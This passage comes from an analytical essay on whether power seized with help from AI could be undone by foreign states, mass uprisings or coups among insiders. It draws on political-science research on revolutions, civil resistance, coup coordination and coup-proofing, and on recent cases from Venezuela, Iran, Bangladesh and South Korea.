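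The United States might also settle for a compliant autocrat. In January, Juan Miguel Matheus warned in the *Journal of Democracy* article "Why the United States Shouldn't Run Venezuela" that autocrats could stay in power by looking after foreign economic and strategic interests. He has since joined the opposition's delegation at the US-backed talks, so he evidently doesn't think that outcome is inevitable.

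Iran's ruling group has survived much heavier attacks. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 killed senior commanders, and further strikes on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A week later the regime named his son Mojtaba as successor, but he had not been seen in public by July (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. By August, former intelligence officials from Iran and Israel thought that the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, might dominate that group (Perry, 2026, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*). If power has moved from clerics to officers, Geddes and colleagues might eventually code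 the old regime as over, even though Iranians would be no closer to choosing their government.

In both countries the ruling group outlasted its leader. Two cases less than a year old can't establish a general pattern, but they fit the older finding about removals that leave institutions unchanged.

### Rulers with nuclear weapons

No foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. A ruler with nuclear weapons might accept the loss of an island or a border province without using them, but he is less likely to hold back when an attacker is trying to remove him, because he has little left to lose.

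Libya is the usual example of what happens to a ruler without nuclear weapons. Early in 2011, Reiter cited Muammar Gaddafi's decision to give up his weapons programmes as evidence that pressure short of war can work. Within weeks NATO had intervened on the side of Libyan rebels, who overthrew Gaddafi that year and then split the country between them. Other rulers almost certainly concluded that giving up such programmes is dangerous, though the case is slightly weaker evidence for this than it looks, since Gaddafi never had a working bomb. North Korea, the usual contrast, went without a foreign invasion for half a century before it tested a bomb. China's protection and the artillery within range of Seoul presumably helped deter attackers.

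Nuclear weapons do not protect a regime from the other ways it can end. The Soviet Union broke up while it owned tens of thousands of warheads, after its elites had grown demoralised, partly by comparison with richer neighbours. In the competing-risks model, a nuclear arsenal removes most of the hazard of overthrow by foreign states and leaves the rest of the total hazard unchanged.

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead in AI, are both nuclear-armed. If someone seized power in either today, foreign armies could not remove him. AI might also take away the pressure outsiders can exert without invading, through sanctions, trade, support for exiles and the existence of rival powers that the ruler has to take into account.

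### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's openly speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and it means a lead large enough for complete world domination.

Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output grows by 30 per cent a year and everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. A 90 per cent share means a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times the starting ratio. The time needed is

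ln 27 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 14.2 years.

It passes half of world output in less than five years. These rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to a 50% share | Years to a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| 30% | 20% | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| 10% | 3% | 16.7 | 50.1 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30.3 | 91.0 |

In the last row, the leader has an advantage of 3.8 percentage points. RAND, an American research organisation, found a boost of that size from AI agents in a simulation of the years to 2045. Most economists expect growth far below 30 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance.

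Forethought's argument needs no fixed gap between growth rates, because it has the gap widen by itself. Today a country cannot turn extra output directly into extra workers. With AGI it could, by building more chips and robots, which would produce more output and so more chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In the essay's simplest model, output after t years is

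Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its size. If one country starts twice as large as another and grows by 10 per cent a year at first, it will be eleven times as large after nine years. The formula reaches infinity in the tenth year, so it can describe only a limited period before technology or resources run out.

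That limit would give other countries a chance to catch up, unless the leader had used its advantage to take something permanent. Forethought suggests that this could be space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay dominant after its technology stopped improving. If a ruler had seized power in that country, this would be the economic side of lock-in.

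### Why the lead might not last

Trade weakens the argument considerably. If the other three quarters of the world economy trade freely with one another, they form a larger unit than the leader and should outgrow it on Forethought's model. A single country would therefore need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Forethought estimates that a rise of that kind would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

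That assumes a clear lead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese organisations now employ about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32 per cent. Computing power also matters, so headcounts are only a rough guide, but they make it hard to take a long American lead for granted. If the two countries reach AGI within months of each other, both should start growing fast, and the ruler of either would still face a rival of similar size.

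Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection, and I think rightly so.

 

Countries and companies that trail in AI can copy the leader's discoveries. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a single graph of performance against computing time, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. When a company sells access to a model, others can also train on the model's answers. Most factories are outside the United States, too. If American AI systems taught German workers to build better robots in German plants, the robots and the know-how would be in Germany. RAND describes a similar view, in which rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage erodes, and contrasts it with one in which AGI lets the leader entrench itself permanently.

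To block this, the leading country would have to forbid profitable sales, which democratic governments find difficult. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) even lists technology exports among the means to American dominance. A seizure of power would reduce this difficulty. Forethought names a coup as one case in which a country might make the effort, because a small group whose obedient AI systems ran the government and the economy could stop the sales. Spies and hackers might still steal models, but if AI research were moving very fast, a stolen model could be badly out of date before the thieves had put it to use.

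Chips give outsiders more direct leverage. No country can make advanced semiconductors alone, and to do so the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share through such a break, and it could also decouple gradually to reduce the loss. So the chip supply constrains a ruler most in the early years, before he has built his own supply chain.

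Nuclear deterrence would also survive a fall in other countries' share of world output. In the first example, their share falls to a tenth, but they produce about 50 per cent more than at the start and still have their warheads. These could deter the leader from conquering them but could do little to remove him, since hardly anyone would believe a threat of nuclear war over another country's constitution. If the leader's AI learned to track submarines and intercept missiles reliably, the warheads would no longer protect these countries from conquest.

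Rivals could act before any of this happened, by embargo, sabotage or attack. Forethought deliberately sets aside military intervention, perhaps the most important obstacle. But economic growth breaks no international rule, and in the early years, when intervention would be easiest, rivals could not be sure that the leading country would pull far ahead. If it had nuclear weapons, they would be risking a catastrophe to prevent something that might never happen.

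### Conditions for outside removal

AI may make it easier for foreign states to remove rulers who have neither a nuclear arsenal nor a lead in AI, which describes the rulers of most countries. Better intelligence and more precise weapons would help an intervening state find and seize a leader, as American forces did in Caracas, but would do little to give that state a reason to intervene or a successor with a following. A ruler could also get AI systems from a powerful patron, and removing that ruler would then require the patron to be willing to switch them off.

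If AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers, an invader would need to control those systems as well as capture the ruler. The new government could then keep the power and water running, which might spare the country some of the collapse seen in Iraq. If the invader captured the ruler but not the systems, the old apparatus would keep working, as in Venezuela, and there would be fewer human insiders to negotiate with.

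To remove the ruler of a leading AI power, foreign states would need to keep comparable AI, a large enough combined share of the world economy to grow at a similar pace, control of some essential part of the chip supply, and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Even then, invasion would be too dangerous. They could threaten to withhold chips and trade, and offer to restore them in return for elections, but this would work only while the ruler still needed what they sold. A group that had seized power would have strong reason to end that dependence quickly, and foreign governments would lose most of their leverage if they spent the intervening time arguing over whether a seizure had taken place.

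## Removal by the population

Foreign states seldom have a strong reason to remove a ruler, but the people he governs often do. They can gather in numbers that the security forces cannot or will not disperse, and they can withhold the work, taxes and military service he depends on. Popular uprisings have brought down governments that looked secure a few months earlier, although most attempts since 2010 have failed.

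### Why regimes that look stable can fall fast

In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to his exiled opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out. The Shah fled in January 1979. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, attributes such surprises to what he calls preference falsification, in which people hide their dislike of the government while the opposition seems weak.

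In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs how others will reward or punish him and how much he will suffer for professing a view he does not hold. The rewards favour whichever side looks larger, and he suffers more the further his professed view is from his real one. As the opposition appears to grow, the rewards shift towards it, and at some point he changes sides. Those who hate the regime most change first, which makes the opposition look larger to everyone else. A minor event can therefore set off a rapid collapse of support. So many hidden grievances then come into the open that the revolution looks inevitable in hindsight.

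*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already shown how much such a chain depends on the exact mix of people. Suppose ten people are standing around a square. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 9, which is the number of others he must see protesting before he joins in. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still protest but nobody would join him, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

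In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share protesting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the protest stops growing at the first point where F(r) = r. A survey of average discontent could not distinguish the two groups, even if everyone answered honestly.

Real crowds are probably less brittle than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps. Suppose the lone protester comes back every evening, and each of the other nine has a 5 per cent chance of joining him on impulse. One such arrival is enough to bring out everybody else, and the chance of at least one is 37 per cent on any one evening and 90 per cent over five. But the ruler can prevent this by arresting the lone protester on the first evening.

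Whether people revolt depends on what they expect others to do, as well as on their own thresholds. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small vanguard that uses violence to change people's beliefs about how much others dislike the government. The model has two equilibria, or self-consistent sets of expectations, and a revolution is possible in only one of them. A hated regime can therefore survive if everyone expects everyone else to stay at home.

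These models explain why revolutions come as a surprise, but they don't help much to identify which calm regimes are fragile. They are also hard to test, since most people reveal their hidden views only after the regime has fallen, when they have reason to exaggerate how long they opposed it. Some rulers really are popular. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, points out that elected leaders who dismantle democracy often have wide support, and that polarised voters are reluctant to join the other side against them. Such a country may have too little hidden opposition for a cascade.

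### How often uprisings succeed

The best-known statistics come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Almost all sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included and counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against about a quarter of the violent ones.

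In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extends the count of campaigns to 2019. She finds that nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often than violent ones, by about the same margin as in the earlier count, but that the success rates of both have fallen sharply in recent years.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
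| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns do better because they attract more people, from more parts of society, and so have more ties to those who keep the regime running. A rule of thumb from the same research is that governments almost always give way once 3.5 per cent of the population joins a campaign at its peak. Movements in Bahrain and Brunei passed that level and still failed.

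The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which covers 1945 to 2013, dates the start of the decline to 2001. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. Organisers could use social media to gather a crowd at short notice, but often lacked the organisation to sustain a strike. Violent fringes, which gave governments an excuse to crack down, appeared in more than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s, up from about a third in earlier decades.

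By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to what rulers had learned. Governments now train soldiers and police not to sympathise with crowds, and they purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt. Some bring in foreigners to shoot at protesters. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that fewer members of the security forces defect as a result. Governments also seem more willing to kill. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. Poor organisation among opponents could also be a cause, since a small crowd gives police less reason to change sides. Opponents can fix that themselves, but they can do much less about a better-trained army.

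The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, reports that since 2010, governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy. This figure is bleaker than the 34 per cent but need not contradict it, because such movements are a narrower group than campaigns to remove a leader or gain independence, and democracy is harder to win than a resignation.

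### How far to trust the figures

Failed nonviolent campaigns are easy to miss, because a peaceful protest that fades rarely makes the international news, while a failed insurgency usually does. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the statistical models in *Why Civil Resistance Works* to see how much such omissions could matter. On average, adding a single unsuccessful nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the main finding. In three of the eight original models, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own, but the book marked it as significant because it was when combined with the number of participants. Dworschak also cites an earlier search of South America by Fabrice Lehoucq, who found thirteen missing campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

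The comparison of success rates is much more robust than the models. Missed failures could bring the nonviolent rate down from 51 to 26 per cent only if they were about as numerous as all the finished nonviolent campaigns that researchers recorded. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin, 2020) added nineteenth-century cases, along with twentieth-century ones that earlier data had left out, and found a nonviolent success rate of 48 per cent. Anisin also objects that the usual coding counts campaigns as nonviolent even when unarmed people rioted or fought back. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) rejects some of his assessments but accepts that he raises valuable points.

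Nonviolent campaigns have probably succeeded more often than violent ones, but it is much less clear that they succeeded because they were nonviolent. People may avoid violence where they already expect the police to hold back. Dworschak's criticism applies less to the decline since the 1990s, because news coverage has improved and researchers now find more of the failed campaigns. Better coverage could also explain part of that decline.

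### Why soldiers and police decide the outcome

In October 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave office. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin among the protesters. A government has far fewer armed men than subjects, so it can hold a capital against a large crowd only if nearly all of those men obey. In Kuran's model, some people's public support counts for more than others', and a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.

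Soldiers, too, have thresholds for refusing orders. The first to refuse may be executed, but a regime cannot punish its whole army, so isolated refusals achieve little. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared the square.

Soldiers also watch for signs of who will win. According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, the Romanian army reluctantly repressed the uprising of December 1989 until it realised that the regime could not be saved. Second- and third-rank party officials, who had been plotting against Nicolae Ceaușescu with retired generals and secret police officers, then used the uprising to take power. The regime fell through both overthrow and fragmentation, and neither the protesters nor the plotters would have found it easy to succeed alone.

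A ruler can reduce the risk that troops will refuse to act against protesters by using troops who have no personal ties to them. These can be foreign troops, like those Saudi Arabia sent to Bahrain in 2011 and Russia sent to Kazakhstan in 2022. Replacing troops with AI systems that always obeyed would eliminate the risk of refusal.

### Removing a government and replacing a regime

Chenoweth usually measures success by the fall of a government, which is only the first of the four degrees of reversal. Sudan's protesters brought down Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, but the generals seized full control again in 2021 and were fighting one another two years later.

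In Bangladesh, student protests against job quotas in July 2024 grew into a revolt against Sheikh Hasina, who had governed since 2009. United Nations investigators estimated that as many as 1,400 people died. Reuters reported that the generals decided on the night of 4 August that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day. An interim government held an election in February 2026, which the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won. Under the rules of Geddes and colleagues, that ended the regime, but voters had a restricted choice because Hasina's party could not stand.

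Syria's regime ended more completely, and by force. The peaceful uprising of 2011 had turned into a civil war after Bashar al-Assad attacked it with his army. In December 2024 armed rebels took Damascus after an offensive of less than two weeks, as Assad's soldiers abandoned their posts. The victors dissolved the army, the security agencies and the ruling party. Their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president without a popular vote, and an interim constitution lets him appoint a third of the legislature.

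Protests in Nepal brought down the government in September 2025 but left the regime in place. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli, who had taken office lawfully, resigned a day after police shot dead nineteen young protesters. A retired chief justice led a caretaker government until an election in March 2026, under the same constitution. Because nobody had seized power, the case shows how quickly a crowd can remove a government, but not whether it could have removed a ruler determined to stay.

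In October 2025, protesters in Madagascar forced out their president when an elite army unit joined them. The unit's colonel then made himself president. In Iran in January 2026, the security forces stayed loyal and killed thousands of protesters, more than 3,000 by the government's own count, and the regime survived.

In all of these countries, the behaviour of the armed forces decided whether the leader fell. Who governed afterwards depended more on who was already organised: an established opposition party in Bangladesh, a rebel army in Syria and a barracks in Madagascar. Nonviolent campaigns seem to leave better prospects for democracy than armed ones. Chenoweth and Stephan found them ten times as likely to be followed by democracy within five years, even counting those that at first failed to remove their opponents. This is consistent with the poor record of coerced endings overall,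 because uprisings are only one kind of coerced ending.

### Workers, taxpayers and recruits

A population can also pressure a ruler without confronting his soldiers. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of the Shah's export income. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government shut all but three checkpoints. Chenoweth thinks that general strikes are more disruptive than marches and that recent movements have neglected them.

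Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that democracy results from such pressure. In a simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, a country earns 100 a year, of which the elite takes 40 and the citizens 60. A revolution would permanently destroy 30 per cent of the economy and leave the citizens with the remaining 70. To prevent a revolution, the elite has to offer the citizens something worth at least 10 a year.

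But citizens can organise a revolt only occasionally, say in one year out of five, during a slump or after a lost war. In the other four years the elite has no reason to pay. If citizens value money now and later equally, the payment in the fifth year would have to be 50 to be worth 10 a year on average, and the elite has only 40. Promises of money therefore can't prevent a revolt, so the elite has to use force or give citizens lasting power over policy, which lets them secure their share every year. If citizens could revolt every second year, a payment of 20 each time would be enough, and the elite could stay in charge.

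The argument fits some extensions of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe better than later transitions. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found many in which the poor had put little pressure on the elite. Even so, the mechanism explains why rulers who need their subjects' cooperation have often had to concede some control in return.

Rulers of oil states are the usual example of rulers who need their population less. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, spend freely on patronage and pay for large security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.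 Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a good deal.

### What automating labour would change

If AI systems and robots did most of the work, a ruler's income would depend on whoever controlled the machines. A strike would barely reduce his income, and he could tax a few companies instead of millions of workers. Rulers of oil states never became this independent of their people, because they still needed men to run the wells and guard the palace. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised his subjects more than $100 billion in new spending.

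But automation would also give people more reason to revolt. In the example above, suppose that it leaves total output at 100 but cuts the citizens' share from 60 to 20, and that a failed revolt leaves them with nothing. A revolt is worth it if the chance of success times the 70 they would get by winning exceeds what they have now. Before automation, the chance had to be above 86 per cent, but afterwards it only has to be above 29 per cent. The ruler is safer only if automation also lets him reduce the chance of success to below 29 per cent, which probably depends more on whether policing is automated than on whether farming is.

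While automation is incomplete, the workers whom machines cannot yet replace, perhaps the engineers who maintain power stations and data centres, could stop far more production per striker than any union can today. But a ruler would have good reason to pay them very well until he could do without them. The comparison with Norway suggests that a population should secure its political rights while its labour still gives it bargaining power.

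### Early evidence on AI and repression

The strongest study of AI's effect on protest so far is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched reports of unrest across China with public records of what local police forces bought. After unrest broke out in an area, the police there bought more facial-recognition systems. People protest less in bad weather, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the systems worked. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the systems.

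This early result comes from contracts signed in the 2010s, before modern language models existed. Most Chinese protests concern wages, land or pollution, so the study measures how well police contain local disputes, not how well they would stop an attempt to overthrow the government. People may also protest less without being less discontented. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and a few called for Xi Jinping to step down. Surveillance did not prevent these protests, though it helped the police find participants afterwards.

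More recent material documents how states use AI but does not measure the effect. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for comparing Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. In January 2026 Iran's government used a much cruder method, cutting off the internet almost entirely.

AI may help rulers most with repression that prevents crowds from forming. Cebul describes elected leaders copying the administrative and pre-emptive methods of established autocracies. In Turkey, attacks on the media and the opposition began early in Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's rule, while the main assault on the courts and civil service followed roughly a decade later. A system that read every message could pick out likely organisers cheaply, and in the ten-person example the ruler needs to find only one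 person. Officials could then cancel an organiser's permit or train ticket without creating a martyr.

### What surveillance cannot tell a ruler

A threshold describes what someone would do in a situation that has not arisen. A clerk who has never complained, even in private, might join a crowd of 100,000 but would never join one of fifty, and she may not know this about herself. Surveillance can record what people say and do while the opposition is weak, but Kuran expects them to hide their views most at that stage. The more aware they are that the state is listening, the more carefully they will behave and the less the state will learn from the recordings.

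The political scientist Eddie Yang calls a version of this problem the digital dictator's dilemma. He found that an AI system for censoring Chinese social media was less accurate when earlier censorship and repression had been heavier, because people had stopped writing the things it needed to learn from. A ruler might avoid this problem by studying behaviour that is harder to fake, such as whom people meet or how they react to small protests elsewhere. Even then, he would have hardly any past examples of the event he was trying to predict.

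AI can also help a ruler's opponents. Chenoweth's lab has been studying whether movements could use it to gather intelligence, plan strategy and identify which of a regime's supporters are wavering. The Ash Center describes how Isabella Picón deployed a chatbot that gave Venezuelans accurate voting information before a recent election. If people had a trustworthy count of how many others were willing to strike, with names kept secret, they could in principle act together instead of risking protesting alone.

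The ruler, however, can order telephone companies to hand over data and can shut down the network, while organisers depend on services that others run and may log. Better information also does not replace force. In Venezuela's 2024 election, opposition volunteers collected and published tally sheets from most polling stations, so much of the country knew that Maduro had lost and that others knew it too. Protests followed, but the armed forces stood by him, and he stayed in power until the American raid.

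## Splits, coups and succession inside the ruling group

Soldiers can end a ruler's rule by refusing to fire on a crowd, but his ministers and generals can also arrest him when there is no crowd. Since the Second World War, ministers and generals have removed far more autocrats than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) looked at autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a regular procedure, and could establish what had happened to 303 of them.

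| What removed the ruler | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures are counts of rulers, and in the data of Geddes and colleagues the regime survived most changes of ruler. Splits are therefore the main danger to a ruler, but a less reliable way to undo his seizure of power.

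### Promises that nobody enforces

The people who run a dictatorship, unlike the directors of a company, have no court to enforce their agreements with one another, because a judge strong enough to overrule the ruler would be a rival for power. The ruler promises his allies posts, money and a say in decisions, and if he breaks his word, all they can do is threaten to overthrow him. Svolik calls the resulting conflict the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

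Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq in 1968 with the help of senior officers. Within about three years he had forced the coup's main military plotters out of their posts, and assassins had killed one of them in Kuwait. Al-Bakr's deputy, Saddam Hussein, pushed him aside in 1979 and then had about twenty leading members of the ruling party shot.

Allies who fear such a purge have to decide when to strike. Suppose they value keeping their lives and posts at 1 and losing them at 0. If they wait, they lose everything with probability w, so waiting is worth 1 − w. If they attempt a coup that succeeds with probability s, it is worth s. They should act when

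s > 1 − w.

In the ruler's first year, a coup might have a 60 per cent chance of success, so it makes sense for his allies to attempt one once the risk of a purge exceeds 40 per cent. If by his fourth year he has replaced enough commanders to cut that chance to 30 per cent, a coup makes sense only if the risk of a purge exceeds 70 per cent. His allies also see only part of what he is doing. A new intelligence chief might be a routine appointment or the start of a purge, and allies who give him the benefit of the doubt several times may no longer be able to threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, whom only death or outsiders are likely to remove.

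Regular meetings of a party committee or cabinet make it harder for a ruler to gather power unnoticed. But such bodies restrain him only while their members can still act against him. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, when Xi Jinping was already too strong for his colleagues to enforce it.

*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) estimated the risks of revolution and coup partly from leaders' health. It found that leaders tended to liberalise when the public was the greater threat and to concentrate power when the elite was. A ruler who had automated the policing of crowds but still relied on human generals might therefore become more repressive, since the remaining danger would come from the people closest to him.

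### Coups as a problem of coordination

About half of all coup attempts fail, often without much fighting. For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups. He argues that each officer mainly wants to be on the same side as the other officers. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he rejects comparing a coup to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or to an election, which the more popular side wins.

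Invented payoffs show how strong this motive can be. Suppose a colonel gains 2 if he joins a coup that succeeds and loses 2 if he opposed it. He loses 10 if he joins one that fails, and nothing changes for him if he stays loyal and it fails. If p is his estimate of the chance of success, he should join when

2p − 10(1 − p) > −2p,

which means when p is above about 0.71. Hating the ruler does not lower that figure as long as the colonel's own battalion is too small to decide the outcome, because he would enjoy the ruler's fall just as much if others had brought it about.

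Plotters therefore try to seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. According to a review of the book in War on the Rocks, Singh thinks they waste their time if they use the broadcast to justify themselves, and should instead claim that the most important commanders have joined them. The claim may come true because other officers believe it. Senior generals have an advantage because they have more connections and influence in the army.

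Broadcasts can stop a coup in the same way. In February 1981, Spanish officers held the parliament in Madrid at gunpoint while other commanders waited to see what would happen. After midnight, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed within hours. Such cases fit Singh's account. The statistical link between broadcasts and success is harder to interpret, because well-organised plotters are more likely both to reach the studio and to win.

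### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. The constitution allowed a majority of the Assembly to cancel the decree. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, lawmakers pushed through the blockade and voted 190 to 0 to revoke it by one in the morning. The 190 included members of Yoon's own party. The cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after it began.

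Insiders at several levels had slowed the operation. A colonel in the command that guards the capital refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters into Seoul's airspace, because nobody had told him clearly what their mission was. The Diplomat (2025) puts the resulting delay at more than forty minutes. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes how the deputy head of the intelligence service ignored Yoon's telephoned order to help arrest a list of people. A lieutenant colonel ordered to drag lawmakers out of the building did as little as he could. The soldiers broke windows and furniture but never fired at citizens.

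Participants have reasons to exaggerate their own resistance. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said three days later that he had defied an order to remove the lawmakers because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Prosecutors soon detained him on treason charges. In The Korea Times's (2024) account, Kwak stopped the advance after his field commanders reported that they could not proceed, which gives his subordinates more of the credit. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests that troops deliberately moved slowly, perhaps because they remembered that the state had prosecuted participants in earlier coups.

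Some on Yoon's side continued to resist. After the Assembly impeached him, he used his presidential guards to block his arrest, and investigators detained him only on a second attempt in January. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April 2025. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, notes that the court rejected Yoon's argument that such a brief decree had done no harm. Yoon's rival Lee Jae Myung won the election that June, which calmed the crisis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

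A district court gave Yoon a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026, and the verdict on his appeal is expected on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In a separate case, an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 to 23 years on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). That case concerns drones he was accused of sending over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

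The seizure was easy to reverse partly because it had only just begun. Nobody had yet lost a post or learned to fear Yoon, the Assembly could still meet, and the public could watch the soldiers hesitate on live television. Even so, a few delays mattered. Kwak said that Yoon wanted the doors broken down because the Assembly had not yet reached its quorum. Nobody can know whether the Assembly would have reached it if the helicopters had arrived forty minutes earlier.

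### What holds a ruling group together

Rulers who expect betrayal arrange their armed forces to make it harder. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own sect or tribe, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the officers and one another. The second army only had to hold out long enough for plotters to doubt that they would win, even if it could not defeat the regular army.

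Erica De Bruin tested part of this in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on presidential guards, militarised police and militias from 1960 to 2010. Coups against rulers who had such counterweights were more likely to fail, but officers did not attempt them less often. Setting up a new counterweight made an attempt more likely in the following year, because the regular army saw that it was losing influence. When rival forces fought, a coup could also grow into a civil war.

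A ruler who announced that autonomous weapons would guard his palace might face the same reaction. His officers would know how long they had before they became unnecessary. If De Bruin's finding carries over to machines, the period just before automation would be unusually dangerous for the ruler and perhaps insiders' best chance to remove him. He could reduce the danger by automating transport and intelligence before weapons, so that no single step looked decisive.

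Other ruling groups stay together because of how they came to power. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that the most durable modern autocracies began in violent social revolutions, such as those in Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. The revolutionaries attacked landowners, churches and foreign interests, and these attacks led to wars against the new regimes. The revolutionaries who survived had fought together and feared the same enemies. They built a new army loyal to the party and destroyed the institutions around which an opposition could have formed.

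Selection explains some of this durability. Revolutionary governments that lost their early wars, such as the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919, disappeared quickly, so the survivors had already proved strong. The cohesion also fades as the founding generation dies. A person who seized power through AI systems might have obedient machines but no such comrades, and any humans he still needed would have little reason beyond pay and fear to stand by him in a crisis.

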